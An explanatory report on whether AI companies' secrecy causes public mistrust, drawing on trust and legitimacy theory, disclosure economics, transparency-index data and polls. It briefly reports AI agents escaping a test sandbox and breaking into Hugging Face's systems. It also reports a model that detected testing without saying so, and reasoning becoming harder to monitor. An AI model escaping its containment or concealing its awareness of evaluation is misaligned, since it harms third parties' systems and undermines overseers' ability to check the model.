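# Secrecy, public mistrust and the legitimacy of AI companies

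## How could secrecy make people mistrust a company?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as frontier developers or AI labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish some facts about their models and withhold others, including much about how they train them. Many people mistrust these companies, and a common explanation is that people mistrust what they cannot examine.

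The explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims and uses terms that are easily confused in everyday speech. Trust is different from trustworthiness, since people can trust a company that does not deserve it. A company can also be transparent without being accountable, if it publishes a great deal but answers to nobody.

### Trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a standard definition of trust: "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control what the other does. This complicates the common explanation, because people need trust most where they cannot check. Patients, for example, trust surgeons to operate on them while they are unconscious, so opacity (the condition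 in which outsiders cannot find out how a company or system works) does not rule trust out.

People can cooperate with someone they don't trust. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an employee works with a coworker she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for harming her. People may also cooperate because they have no alternative. Daily use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that someone trusts its maker, because their employer may have chosen the tool or their tasks may be too trivial to put anything at risk.

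Trust depends partly on how one party rates another's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a person may think a developer brilliant at building models but doubt that it knows how to test them for danger. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting party for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, and people judge it by past consistency, whether actions match words, and what third parties report. Most people would not credit a company with integrity if it consistently pursued profit at any cost, even though it would be predictable. These judgments are perceptions, whereas a company's actual trustworthiness depends on whether it is competent, honest and concerned for the people it affects. Because the two can differ, the philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that the aim should be well-placed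 trust, not simply more trust.

In this model, secrecy can lower trust in two ways. First, without test results, outsiders have little evidence for judging a developer's ability, so they fall back on what Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust, a person's general tendency to trust across situations. Low trust in an AI lab may then reflect only a low opinion of large companies. Second, people judge the secrecy itself. Several earlier researchers had listed openness as a separate basis for trust. Mayer and colleagues include it in the other factors, treating openness towards the trusting party as a sign of benevolence and openness in general as a sign of integrity. On that reading, people would think worse of a company's character for refusing to publish safety tests, whatever the tests found.

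Mayer and colleagues built the model for two specific parties inside an organisation who learn about each other through direct dealings, which limits how well it applies here. They expect integrity to matter most early on, when a person can learn about the other party from third parties but has little direct evidence of goodwill. Most people never get past that stage with an AI company, which they know mainly from its products and the news.

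### Legitimacy

Unlike trust, which is about what people will risk, legitimacy is about whether an organisation is entitled to act as it does. In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defined it as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by a society's norms and beliefs. Most later research follows this definition. Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a programmer approves of an AI company because its model saves her hours a week. Moral legitimacy rests on the judgement that the organisation's actions are right. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being comprehensible and familiar, to the point where people take the organisation for granted, as they do with banks, whose existence hardly anyone questions.

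Secrecy should do little harm to pragmatic legitimacy, since the programmer can see for herself what the tool does for her. It is more likely to damage moral legitimacy, because people need facts about a company's conduct to judge whether it is acting rightly, and many of them regard concealment as wrong in itself. Secrecy could weaken cognitive legitimacy by making a company too hard to understand to be taken for granted, or strengthen it by keeping the company from attracting attention.

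The harm secrecy does also depends on whether people are already questioning the company. *Organizational Legitimacy*, which Suchman later wrote with Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), describes four states an organisation can be in: accepted, when people take it for granted; proper, when someone has examined and approved it; debated; and illegitimate. In its example, shoppers accept a food company without thinking, while inspectors regularly examine it and find it proper, until an outbreak of listeria moves it into debate. Secrecy does a company little harm while people accept it without question. Once the debate has started, someone has to examine the company before it can become accepted or proper again, and secrecy hinders that examination.

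Deephouse and colleagues also draw on an older distinction between performance challenges, in which critics accuse an organisation of failing at its job, and value challenges, in which they deny that it should be doing the job at all. A developer can answer someone who suspects that it tests its models badly by disclosing how it tests them. Disclosure is much less useful for answering someone who thinks that no private company should build such systems, and who may already understand what the company is doing.

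All of this concerns perceived legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is whether the company's power and conduct are in fact justified, whatever people believe. Suchman's moral legitimacy is a kind of perceived legitimacy, despite its name. Stephens (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, reviewed research on companies' carbon emissions and found that researchers use "legitimacy" both for how a company looks and for whether its actions match the values in question. The difference matters because a company can "greenwash" by appearing to meet those values when its actions don't, and an AI developer could do the same with safety.

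### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as fines or a veto, or informal, such as bad publicity. Somebody other than the forum may impose them; for example, an ombudsman who can only criticise may still prompt a parliament to act. Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information.

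By this test, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. A system card, for example, is a document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities, risks and safeguards. If the developer writes it by choice, decides what goes in and need not answer questions about it, the card informs people but does not make the company accountable. A journalist who reads it and presses the company in public adds a little accountability. Conversely, a developer that had to give confidential test results to a regulator, and could not release the model until the regulator was satisfied, would be accountable even if the public saw none of the results.

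This also matters for trust, because control can substitute for it. People who doubt a company's motives may still accept its products if they believe someone competent is watching the company and can punish it.

### Where opacity comes from

Secrecy is one of three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). First, companies and governments hide algorithms to protect an advantage over competitors or to stop people from gaming the system. Second, most people cannot read code, so they would not understand a program even if it were published. Third, a machine learning system adjusts very large numbers of internal values to fit its data, and the result is not a set of rules that a person would write or follow. Even a specialist with full access may be unable to say why the system produced a given output.

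Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. Disclosure or inspection can end deliberate secrecy. If people lack the technical literacy to understand the material, they need education or experts they trust to read it for them. Machine learning is also inscrutable in itself. The developer does not have an explanation either, so publishing every number inside a model could leave most critics understanding it no better. Only better scientific understanding can reduce this inscrutability.

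A company that hides a danger it knows about can be blamed for hiding it, while a company that doesn't know about the danger can't, although its ignorance may be more alarming. Outsiders may be unable to tell which is the case.

### Good sellers among bad ones

Economists have a precise account of the first route, in which people lack the evidence to tell good from bad. They call it information asymmetry when one party knows much more than the other about something both depend on. The classic treatment is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, judged the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

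Suppose that half the used cars in a town are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. Owners know which kind they have, but buyers cannot tell, so they offer the average, $7,000. An owner who wants $8,000 for a good car keeps it, while an owner who would take $3,000 for a lemon accepts. Buyers can work out that any car on sale at $7,000 must be a lemon, so they will pay no more than $4,000. The good cars disappear from the market, although buyers would have paid $10,000 for cars whose owners wanted only $8,000.

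Whether the market collapses depends on the price that owners of good cars will accept and the share of cars that are good. If those owners would accept 6, the offer of 7 is enough and every car sells. If they want at least 8, their cars sell only if at least two thirds of all the cars are good, because the average value then reaches 8. In Akerlof's own example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no car sells at any price.

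The same reasoning applies to AI developers, with the trust of customers, regulators and the public in place of the price of a car. If careful developers deserve a trust score of 10 and careless ones 4, outsiders who cannot tell them apart give everyone 7. A careful developer spends money on longer testing and delays its releases, but gets the same 7 as a rival that did neither. It can then stop paying for care that nobody sees and stay in the industry, whereas the good cars leave the market. Akerlof makes the general point that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group and not to the seller who supplied it.

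The analogy is imperfect. Akerlof's car sellers know what they are selling, but a developer may not know what its model can do. A buyer who dislikes the odds can decline to buy a used car, but people whose jobs or safety depend on AI cannot avoid its effects. Driving a car reveals its faults, whereas a model may behave well in ordinary use for years and then fail badly in a rare situation.

Even taken at face value, the model does not predict that openness would make people trust AI companies more on the whole, because 7 was already the correct average. If everyone could see inside the companies, trust in the careful developers would rise to 10 and trust in the careless ones would fall to 4. The average would stay at 7 until the prospect of earning a 10 persuaded some careless developers to change. Openness is also not the only remedy. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among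 the institutions that develop to deal with uncertain quality, and each can reassure a buyer who never inspects the product.

### When silence counts as bad news

Good sellers get stuck in Akerlof's market because they cannot prove their quality. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that the outcome reverses if sellers can prove it at no cost. In one application, *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that a buyer should expect whatever a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

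Imagine five developers whose safety work deserves scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free. If all stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 6, so the developers with 8 and 10 disclose their scores. The remaining three average 4, which gives the developer with 6 a reason to disclose too. That leaves 2 and 4, with an average of 3, so the developer with 4 also discloses. Outsiders can then infer that the one still silent has the lowest score. Economists call this process unravelling. Autor's lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), present it as roughly the inverse of the lemons result. Which of the two occurs depends on whether there is a credible way to disclose and what it costs.

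This is the clearest case of the second route, because the secrecy itself is the evidence. If unravelling described the AI industry, mistrusting a silent company would be sound reasoning, but hardly any company would be silent. Unravelling is also known to fail under several conditions that seem to exist in this industry.

The simplest reason to stay silent is the cost of disclosure. In Autor's example, buyers will pay 50% more for an appraised painting than it is worth to its owner, and an appraisal costs $5,000. An owner who values a painting at less than $10,000 will not have it appraised, because the fee would exceed the gain from the sale. For an AI developer, disclosure also has the drawback of giving information to rivals. An outsider who knows about these drawbacks has less reason to treat silence as an admission of bad news.

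A company may also have no way to prove its claims. The sellers in these models can stay silent or speak vaguely, but they cannot lie. In contrast, a careless AI developer can say it tested a model thoroughly, just as a careful one can. Such claims start to help people tell the two apart only when someone independent can check them or when false claims carry a penalty.

Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that the company has information. If it might honestly have none, they can't tell what its silence means, and companies with bad news can pass for companies with no news. Because AI models are inscrutable, a developer that publishes nothing about a dangerous ability may have found it and kept quiet, or may never have found it.

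Finally, the audience has to notice the silence and think about it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then acted. The informed players disclosed good news but withheld bad news, whereas full unravelling would have left at most the worst news undisclosed. Many of the recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". The public gets little such feedback about AI safety, so it may be slow to get better at interpreting silence. However, a laboratory game between strangers differs from the situation of a famous company under press scrutiny, where journalists may notice the silence and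 point it out to everyone else.

The effect of secrecy on trust depends on how people interpret it. The five developers deserve an average trust score of 6. If the public takes silence as proof of the worst and gives each of them 2, full disclosure raises the average to 6. If the public assumes 6 for each, disclosure shifts trust among the companies but leaves the average unchanged. If it assumes 8, secrecy has kept trust higher than the companies deserve, and disclosure will lower the average to 6.

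### Three claims to test

"Opacity drives mistrust" comes apart into three claims, and evidence can count against each one separately:

1. People perceive AI companies as opaque.
2. That perception lowers their trust.
3. Removing the opacity would raise it.

The first is about what people have in mind before anyone prompts them. It would be hard to defend if people who mistrust AI companies seldom mentioned secrecy when asked to give their reasons in their own words, or if they had no idea which companies publish more than others. A poll in which large majorities say that AI companies should be more transparent is weak evidence for it, because few people will argue for less transparency, and people may agree with a pollster's statement without having thought of it before.

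A correlation is not enough to support the second claim. People who dislike a company for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, may assume that it is hiding something, in which case mistrust causes the perception of secrecy rather than the reverse. A general suspicion of big business could also cause both. The claim would look weak if the link between perceived secrecy and mistrust disappeared when researchers compared people with similar attitudes to companies in general. An experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could describe the same company to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group that the company withholds its safety tests, and compare how much each group trusts it. If trust did not differ, the second claim would fail, at least for that kind of secrecy.

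The third claim needs evidence from actual disclosure. It would count against the claim if people in experiments read real information about a company and did not trust it more, or if a company or an industry opened up and trust did not recover over the following years. Studies need to separate the effect of disclosing information from the effect of the information itself. Someone who reads that a model passed its safety tests may trust the developer more because the result was good, so the fair comparison is with someone who got the same result from another source. Studies also need to test the disclosure of bad results, since a company that discloses only good news is still opaque.

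One of these claims can be true while another is false. Secrecy might have caused the mistrust, but openness might still fail to cure it, because the facts turn out to be bad or because people no longer believe what the company publishes. Disclosure might also raise trust among people who had never thought about secrecy. Even if all three claims were false, the case for making AI companies accountable would be just as strong, because a forum needs information to judge a company's conduct whether or not disclosure raises public trust.

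## What do AI companies keep secret, and what do they not know themselves?

Frontier developers publish a lot of material with each new model, but little of it explains how they built the model. The most detailed record of what they disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. (Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose models that people adapt to many uses.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the latest edition, covers 13 companies, including the best-known frontier developers and a few smaller firms that sell mainly to businesses.

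### What developers publish and withhold

The table lists nine things a developer could reveal. Most of the figures come from Wan and colleagues and describe each company's flagship model in 2025.

| Information | Usual status | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Mostly secret | 5 of 13 companies released them, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba |
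| Architecture, the model's internal design | Mostly secret | 5 described it in detail; Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points even for basic facts about the model |
| Training data | Mostly secret | 8 disclosed nothing about its size or make-up; only IBM named the sources it had licensed |
| Computing power used in training | Mostly secret | 9 named their provider; only IBM and Writer gave the amount |
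| Raw reasoning text, which a model writes on the way to an answer | Partly public | DeepSeek's R1 showed it to users in full; OpenAI's o3 showed a summary |
| Test results | Partly public | 12 published tests of ability; 4 published tests of risk when they released the model |
| Incidents | Partly public | Companies publish reports on some of them |
| Usage | Partly public | No company gave detailed figures on the amount; Anthropic published studies of what people use its models for |
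| Internal deployment | Mostly secret | 7 described the stages of a release, which can include use inside the company |

None of the nine is usually public in full. Every company did disclose more routine information: terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and rules on who may use it and for what.

Companies seem fairly open about test results, but outsiders can rarely check them. Only IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of ability, and only IBM did so for its tests of risk. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers, so a high score would be weak evidence of ability. Wan and colleagues point out that tests of ability help sell a product, while reports of risk could expose a company to lawsuits. The pattern resembles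 the laboratory game in which players revealed good news and withheld bad news.

Some companies do report bad news about their own models. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that its Claude models took during tests and internal use. OpenAI published a report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes from a separate investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to turn into a product.

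Outsiders might never have heard of that model without the incident, because companies seldom describe internal deployment. This is the use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. The Index barely covers it either. Its closest indicator is whether a company describes the stages of a model's release.

### How the Index scores companies

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and the remaining 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

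Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for reports, and 7 agreed. The researchers wrote reports on another 6 from public sources, using an AI agent to help them search. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised the scores by almost 10 points on average. The Stanford centre that houses the Index has partnerships with Google and IBM, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the results.

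All points count the same, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for revealing how much computing power went into training. Companies also earn points for disclosure regardless of their conduct, so one can score well by being frank about a poor practice. Because the Index measures only what the public can see, a company that privately showed all its test results to a regulator would gain little.

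The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM came top in 2025 with 95, the highest score in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Elon Musk's xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

These averages are a poor guide to the trend. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as in 2023 but began asking companies to submit reports, and this change produced much of the rise. In 2025, 55 of the indicators were new, 36 were revised and 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. A developer could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

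The set of companies changed too. The four newcomers averaged about 22 points, and the nine companies that appeared in both years fell by only about 6 points on average, while the overall average fell by 17. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That probably lowered scores, because a company writing its own report can add facts that no outsider could find. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25.

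Companies that stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it submitted its own report in both years, so a change in who wrote the report cannot explain the fall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. The French company Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, but its case is less clear because it did not submit a report in 2025 and its new flagship model had secret weights, whereas an earlier one had public weights.

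The industry was most opaque in four areas. On average, companies earned only 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact on society. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy, emissions or water involved in training. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to say little about their training data. IBM and Writer say they do not know how much their models are used or for what, because the businesses running the models do not tell them. Other developers have more usage data to share. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, for example, links to a dataset for outside researchers who study how people use Claude.

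IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends largely on each company's choices. IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about how much they used.

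Companies that sell to businesses were much more open than those that sell to consumers. The four business-facing companies averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both markets averaged 30, and the two consumer-facing ones, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. Members of the public therefore deal mostly with the companies that disclose least. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and so wants to know about its data and tests, whereas ordinary users can do little with such details. The groups are small, however, and one business-facing company, Amazon, scored only 39. All four business-facing companies also wrote their own reports, so it is fairer to compare them with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which did too. Those three averaged 36, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

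### How companies keep information inside

The companies give several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary, and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that details about training data could help people poison the data by planting harmful material in it, and that figures on computing power and architecture could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. It treated the total cost of a model as highly confidential business information, and cited the lack of a standard way to report environmental effects. Among the companies that declined to take part in the Index, one said that it was not an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit firms selling to businesses,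 and another that its team was too busy.

Employees know much of what the companies withhold, so secrecy also depends on what employees can say. Technology companies commonly use agreements to protect trade secrets, but those OpenAI gave to departing staff went further, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024. They barred former employees for life from criticising the company, and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

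Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then reported that company documents with Altman's signature contained such terms. OpenAI dropped the provision and released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

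The agreements made it hard to interpret the silence of people who left. A researcher who resigned without comment might have had no complaint, or might have signed a contract not to voice one. Because the contract was also secret, outsiders had little reason to suspect it and could easily have taken silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

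California has since closed part of that gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or within the company. An employee who went to a newspaper would have to rely on other laws. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

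### What developers cannot explain

One way to distinguish a company's secrets from what it does not know itself is to ask whether an employee with full access could find the answer. An OpenAI engineer could look up how much computing power went into a model, but not why the model gave a particular answer. Some questions fall in between because the company could find the answer but may never have tried. For example, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are hiding how much their training data overlaps with test questions or have not measured it.

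Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the models behind chatbots as "grown, not built". Anyone who runs one on their own computer can see every simulated neuron and connection, and which neurons become active when the model answers a question, but still not know how it arrives at the answer. These patterns of activity, called activations, are long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls them opaque to a human reader.

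Publishing the weights would therefore give outsiders the same view of the model that its developer has, and the same difficulty understanding it. They could run the model, modify it and experiment on its internals, which is valuable for research. But they could not learn from the weights which tests the company had run or what it had found. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published the weights of their flagship models, yet they scored 32, 31 and 26 on the Index, far below Writer, which did not publish its flagship model's weights.

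Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer models, much as a programmer might work out what an unfamiliar program does. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had changed course, partly because safety researchers increasingly need interpretability to catch and explain misbehaviour in today's models. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

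A model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor for problems than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trend continues, a company that published all of its models' raw reasoning would reveal less and less about how they reach their answers.

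Translating activations into words has worked better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes detected that it was being tested without writing this down. The training does not explicitly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey argues that because written reasoning may become less informative, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

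Other researchers are more hopeful about understanding models directly. Early work had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, which would make it futile to study neurons one at a time. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the evidence. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of an early image model, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, though he calls this a working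 hypothesis. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a step towards explaining why a model made a particular decision.

Secrecy also slows research that could make AI models easier to understand. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but regrets that outsiders do not know whether the techniques apply to commercial models whose architecture is not public.

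Sometimes the evidence is missing. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR's investigators had to rely mainly on what the agents had written. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. Henry notes that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity during the incident. If so, no disclosure rule could have revealed that evidence, because the company never collected it.

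## Do polls show that opacity is why people mistrust AI companies?

Polls show that many people in the United States and Britain mistrust AI companies. They show much less about why, partly because pollsters seldom ask for reasons and many of their questions are not about the companies that build the models.

### How widespread the mistrust is

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 59% had little or no confidence that US companies could develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. British opinion looks similar. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reported that most Britons had a negative view of AI firms in autumn 2026, although tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI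 companies*, reported that three in five were not fans of the AI giants.

Many people also distrust the leaders of technology companies. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine named technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that at least 65% distrusted each leader. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

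Other widely reported figures don't measure trust in AI companies specifically. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans in 2026 trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, but the question covered businesses in general, including supermarkets that schedule shifts with AI as well as OpenAI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of another 3,488 adults, surveyed in June 2026, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. YouGov (2026) asked about the technology itself and found in February that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in it.

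Someone can dislike a company and still trust its product. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults about chatbots. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the information chatbots gave on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters. The respondents were recruited through an online platform and 59% had a degree, so the general public may be warier. Even so, many people seem willing to rely on answers from models whose workings nobody can fully explain. They are more cautious when the stakes are higher. In a British YouGov survey the same month, only 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions.

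### The reasons people give

The most direct support for the opacity explanation comes from an earlier Gallup poll, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Gallup asked 5,835 US adults which action on a list businesses could take to most reduce their concerns about AI. Transparency about how businesses use AI came first with 57%, and no other action got more than 34%.

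This is weak evidence of what caused the concern, because Gallup asked what would ease it. People may most want something whose absence didn't cause their concern, just as a patient with a broken leg may most want painkillers.

A list also limits what people can answer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people who opposed an AI data centre in their community three possible reasons. Electricity costs were a reason for 72%, water use for 64% and noise for 41%. Anyone who opposed the data centre because they distrusted AI companies could not say so. Gallup's respondents could likewise choose only among the remedies on its list.

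Transparency can also mean many things, including a shop telling customers they are talking to a chatbot. Poll respondents who picked "transparency" may have had no interest in a developer's training data or safety tests.

Morning Consult, a US polling company, asked about the developers more directly. In May 2026 it asked 1,048 US adults which statements about American AI companies they agreed with (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Of 16 criticisms, the most widely shared were that people have used the companies' products to spread misinformation or fake content (39%) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). Some also agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk (33%), train AI on people's data without clear consent (32%) and put profit before the public good (31%).

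None of the 16 criticisms was simply that the companies are secretive, so Morning Consult could not have found that secrecy was the main complaint. The poll did include candour among the compliments, and only 13% agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products. But the same share agreed that the companies are sincerely interested in limiting harm, and the same share that they respond quickly when their products cause it. Just 12% found their leaders generally credible and trustworthy. People who think badly of a company tend to rate it poorly on every question about its character, so the low score for candour could be a result of mistrust.

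A better test is to let people answer in their own words. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans what they would want to say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, and sorted the 1,184 interviews into 13 themes. The most common theme was everyday use, which 63% raised, mostly positively. The accuracy and bias of information came second. The companies' responsibility and trustworthiness came up in 32% of interviews, work and the economy in 29%, privacy in 21% and long-term risks to humanity in 20%.

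The 32% is weaker support for the opacity explanation than it appears, because YouGov's theme combined transparency with profit motives and the ethics of developers. The share who complained about secrecy must be smaller, and YouGov doesn't report it. One woman in this group, for example, wanted companies kept out of regulation because she expected profit to sway their decisions. The opening question asked people to imagine talking to the companies' leaders, which may also have steered their answers towards the companies. The respondents had volunteered to chat with an AI interviewer, so they do not represent Americans in general.

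Some interviewees raised opacity without prompting. One man wanted companies to explain how AI works, what data it uses and how it reaches decisions. But nothing in the interviews suggests that opacity is the main reason people mistrust the companies.

### Changes over time

If people mistrust AI companies because they see them as opaque, the two opinions should tend to rise and fall together. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026, and opinion of AI became much more negative over that year.

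| Opinion | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses are not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI | 73% | 76% | +3 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 |
| The people or organisations leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% | 55% | +11 |
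| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | +14 |

Complaints about transparency barely changed. The 2026 poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so a rise of 3 points could be due to chance, but rises of 10 points or more are very unlikely to be.

The rise in the transparency figure was small, even allowing for its limited room to grow. In 2025, 73% of people already held that view, and the 3-point rise equals 11% of the remaining 27%. The equivalent figure is 16% for the view that AI's leaders do not represent people's interests, 20% for harm in daily life and 32% for jobs.

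Of the five questions, the one about interests comes closest to measuring trust in the developers. The share who felt that those leading AI development represented their interests stayed at 5%, while the share who said they did not know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%. The increase in people with an opinion was therefore entirely among critics.

These results count against the idea that opinion soured because people came to see businesses as more secretive. But even if secrecy has not increased, it can help explain why mistrust was high to begin with, and it may bother people more as the stakes rise. For example, staff who rarely think about their managers' private meetings start to mind them when they hear rumours of redundancies. Quinnipiac, like Gallup, asked about businesses that use AI, so its poll may have missed a change in how people saw the companies that develop it.

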